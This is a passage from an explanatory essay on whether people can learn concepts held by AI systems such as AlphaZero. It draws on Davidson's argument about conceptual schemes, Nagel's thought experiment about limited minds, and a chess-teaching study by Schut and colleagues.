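Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim discuss two further objections that would make shared concepts unnecessary, namely that researchers only need a complete map of a model's features and circuits, and that a true explanation should leave nothing out. They reply that biologists have a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* but still lack a meaningful understanding of how its nervous system works. They add that no level of detail is obviously the right one, since a network also consists of atoms. But a map may still help people find concepts worth learning, since Schut and colleagues found theirs by analysing the network's internal state.

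### Could some concepts be beyond us?

Even with unlimited examples, people might be unable to learn some machine concepts. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to doubt the most extreme version of this idea in his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. He argued that it makes no sense to suppose that there is a whole system of concepts that we could not translate at all:

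1. Two languages express different systems of concepts only if speakers can't translate between them.
2. For an untranslatable language to express a system of concepts, many of its sentences would have to be true.
3. We grasp what it is for a sentence to be true through statements like "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", which translate the sentence into our own language.
4. So we have no idea what it would be for a language to be largely true but untranslatable.

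Davidson also discussed partial failures of translation. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have misjudged the position of the mast or may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. We can tell which only by assuming that the friend is right about most other things. We can therefore identify differences in concepts only against a background of agreement, and it may not be clear whether a given difference is in concepts or beliefs.

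AlphaZero's bishop move raises the same question. AlphaZero may have a concept that the grandmaster lacks, or both may have the same concepts of weakness and sacrifice and differ only in which side they judge better once the queen is gone. Schut and colleagues could ask this only because AlphaZero and the grandmasters share so much, including the rules, the pieces and the aim of winning.

The argument doesn't rule out machine-only concepts. It is compatible with a language lacking a word and later gaining one, as chess players gained "fork" and "pin". It is also about whole languages, and a single feature contains no statements to translate. Researchers can show that a feature predicts new data, and so isn't noise, before they know what it means.

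The argument also doesn't show that people could learn every concept. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could speak and reason, but they would never understand general relativity. A philosopher like Davidson among them might wrongly conclude that they could understand every truth. Other beings could likewise have concepts that we could never learn.

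We can't tell from the chess study whether AlphaZero has such concepts, because Schut and colleagues selected ideas that another network could learn quickly and taught them to people who were unusually likely to understand them. The players' failure to improve on five of the 13 concepts is weak evidence, because each score is based on about four puzzles before the teaching and four after, and the players had limited time.

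Some concepts may be hard for people because they involve too much information at once. Suppose a direction in AlphaZero depends on 200 small features of a position, and no short list of them predicts it well. A grandmaster with a computer could calculate its value and use it to choose better moves, and so would pass the test of solving problems they couldn't solve before. Without the computer, the grandmaster might still be unable to recognize the concept in a position.
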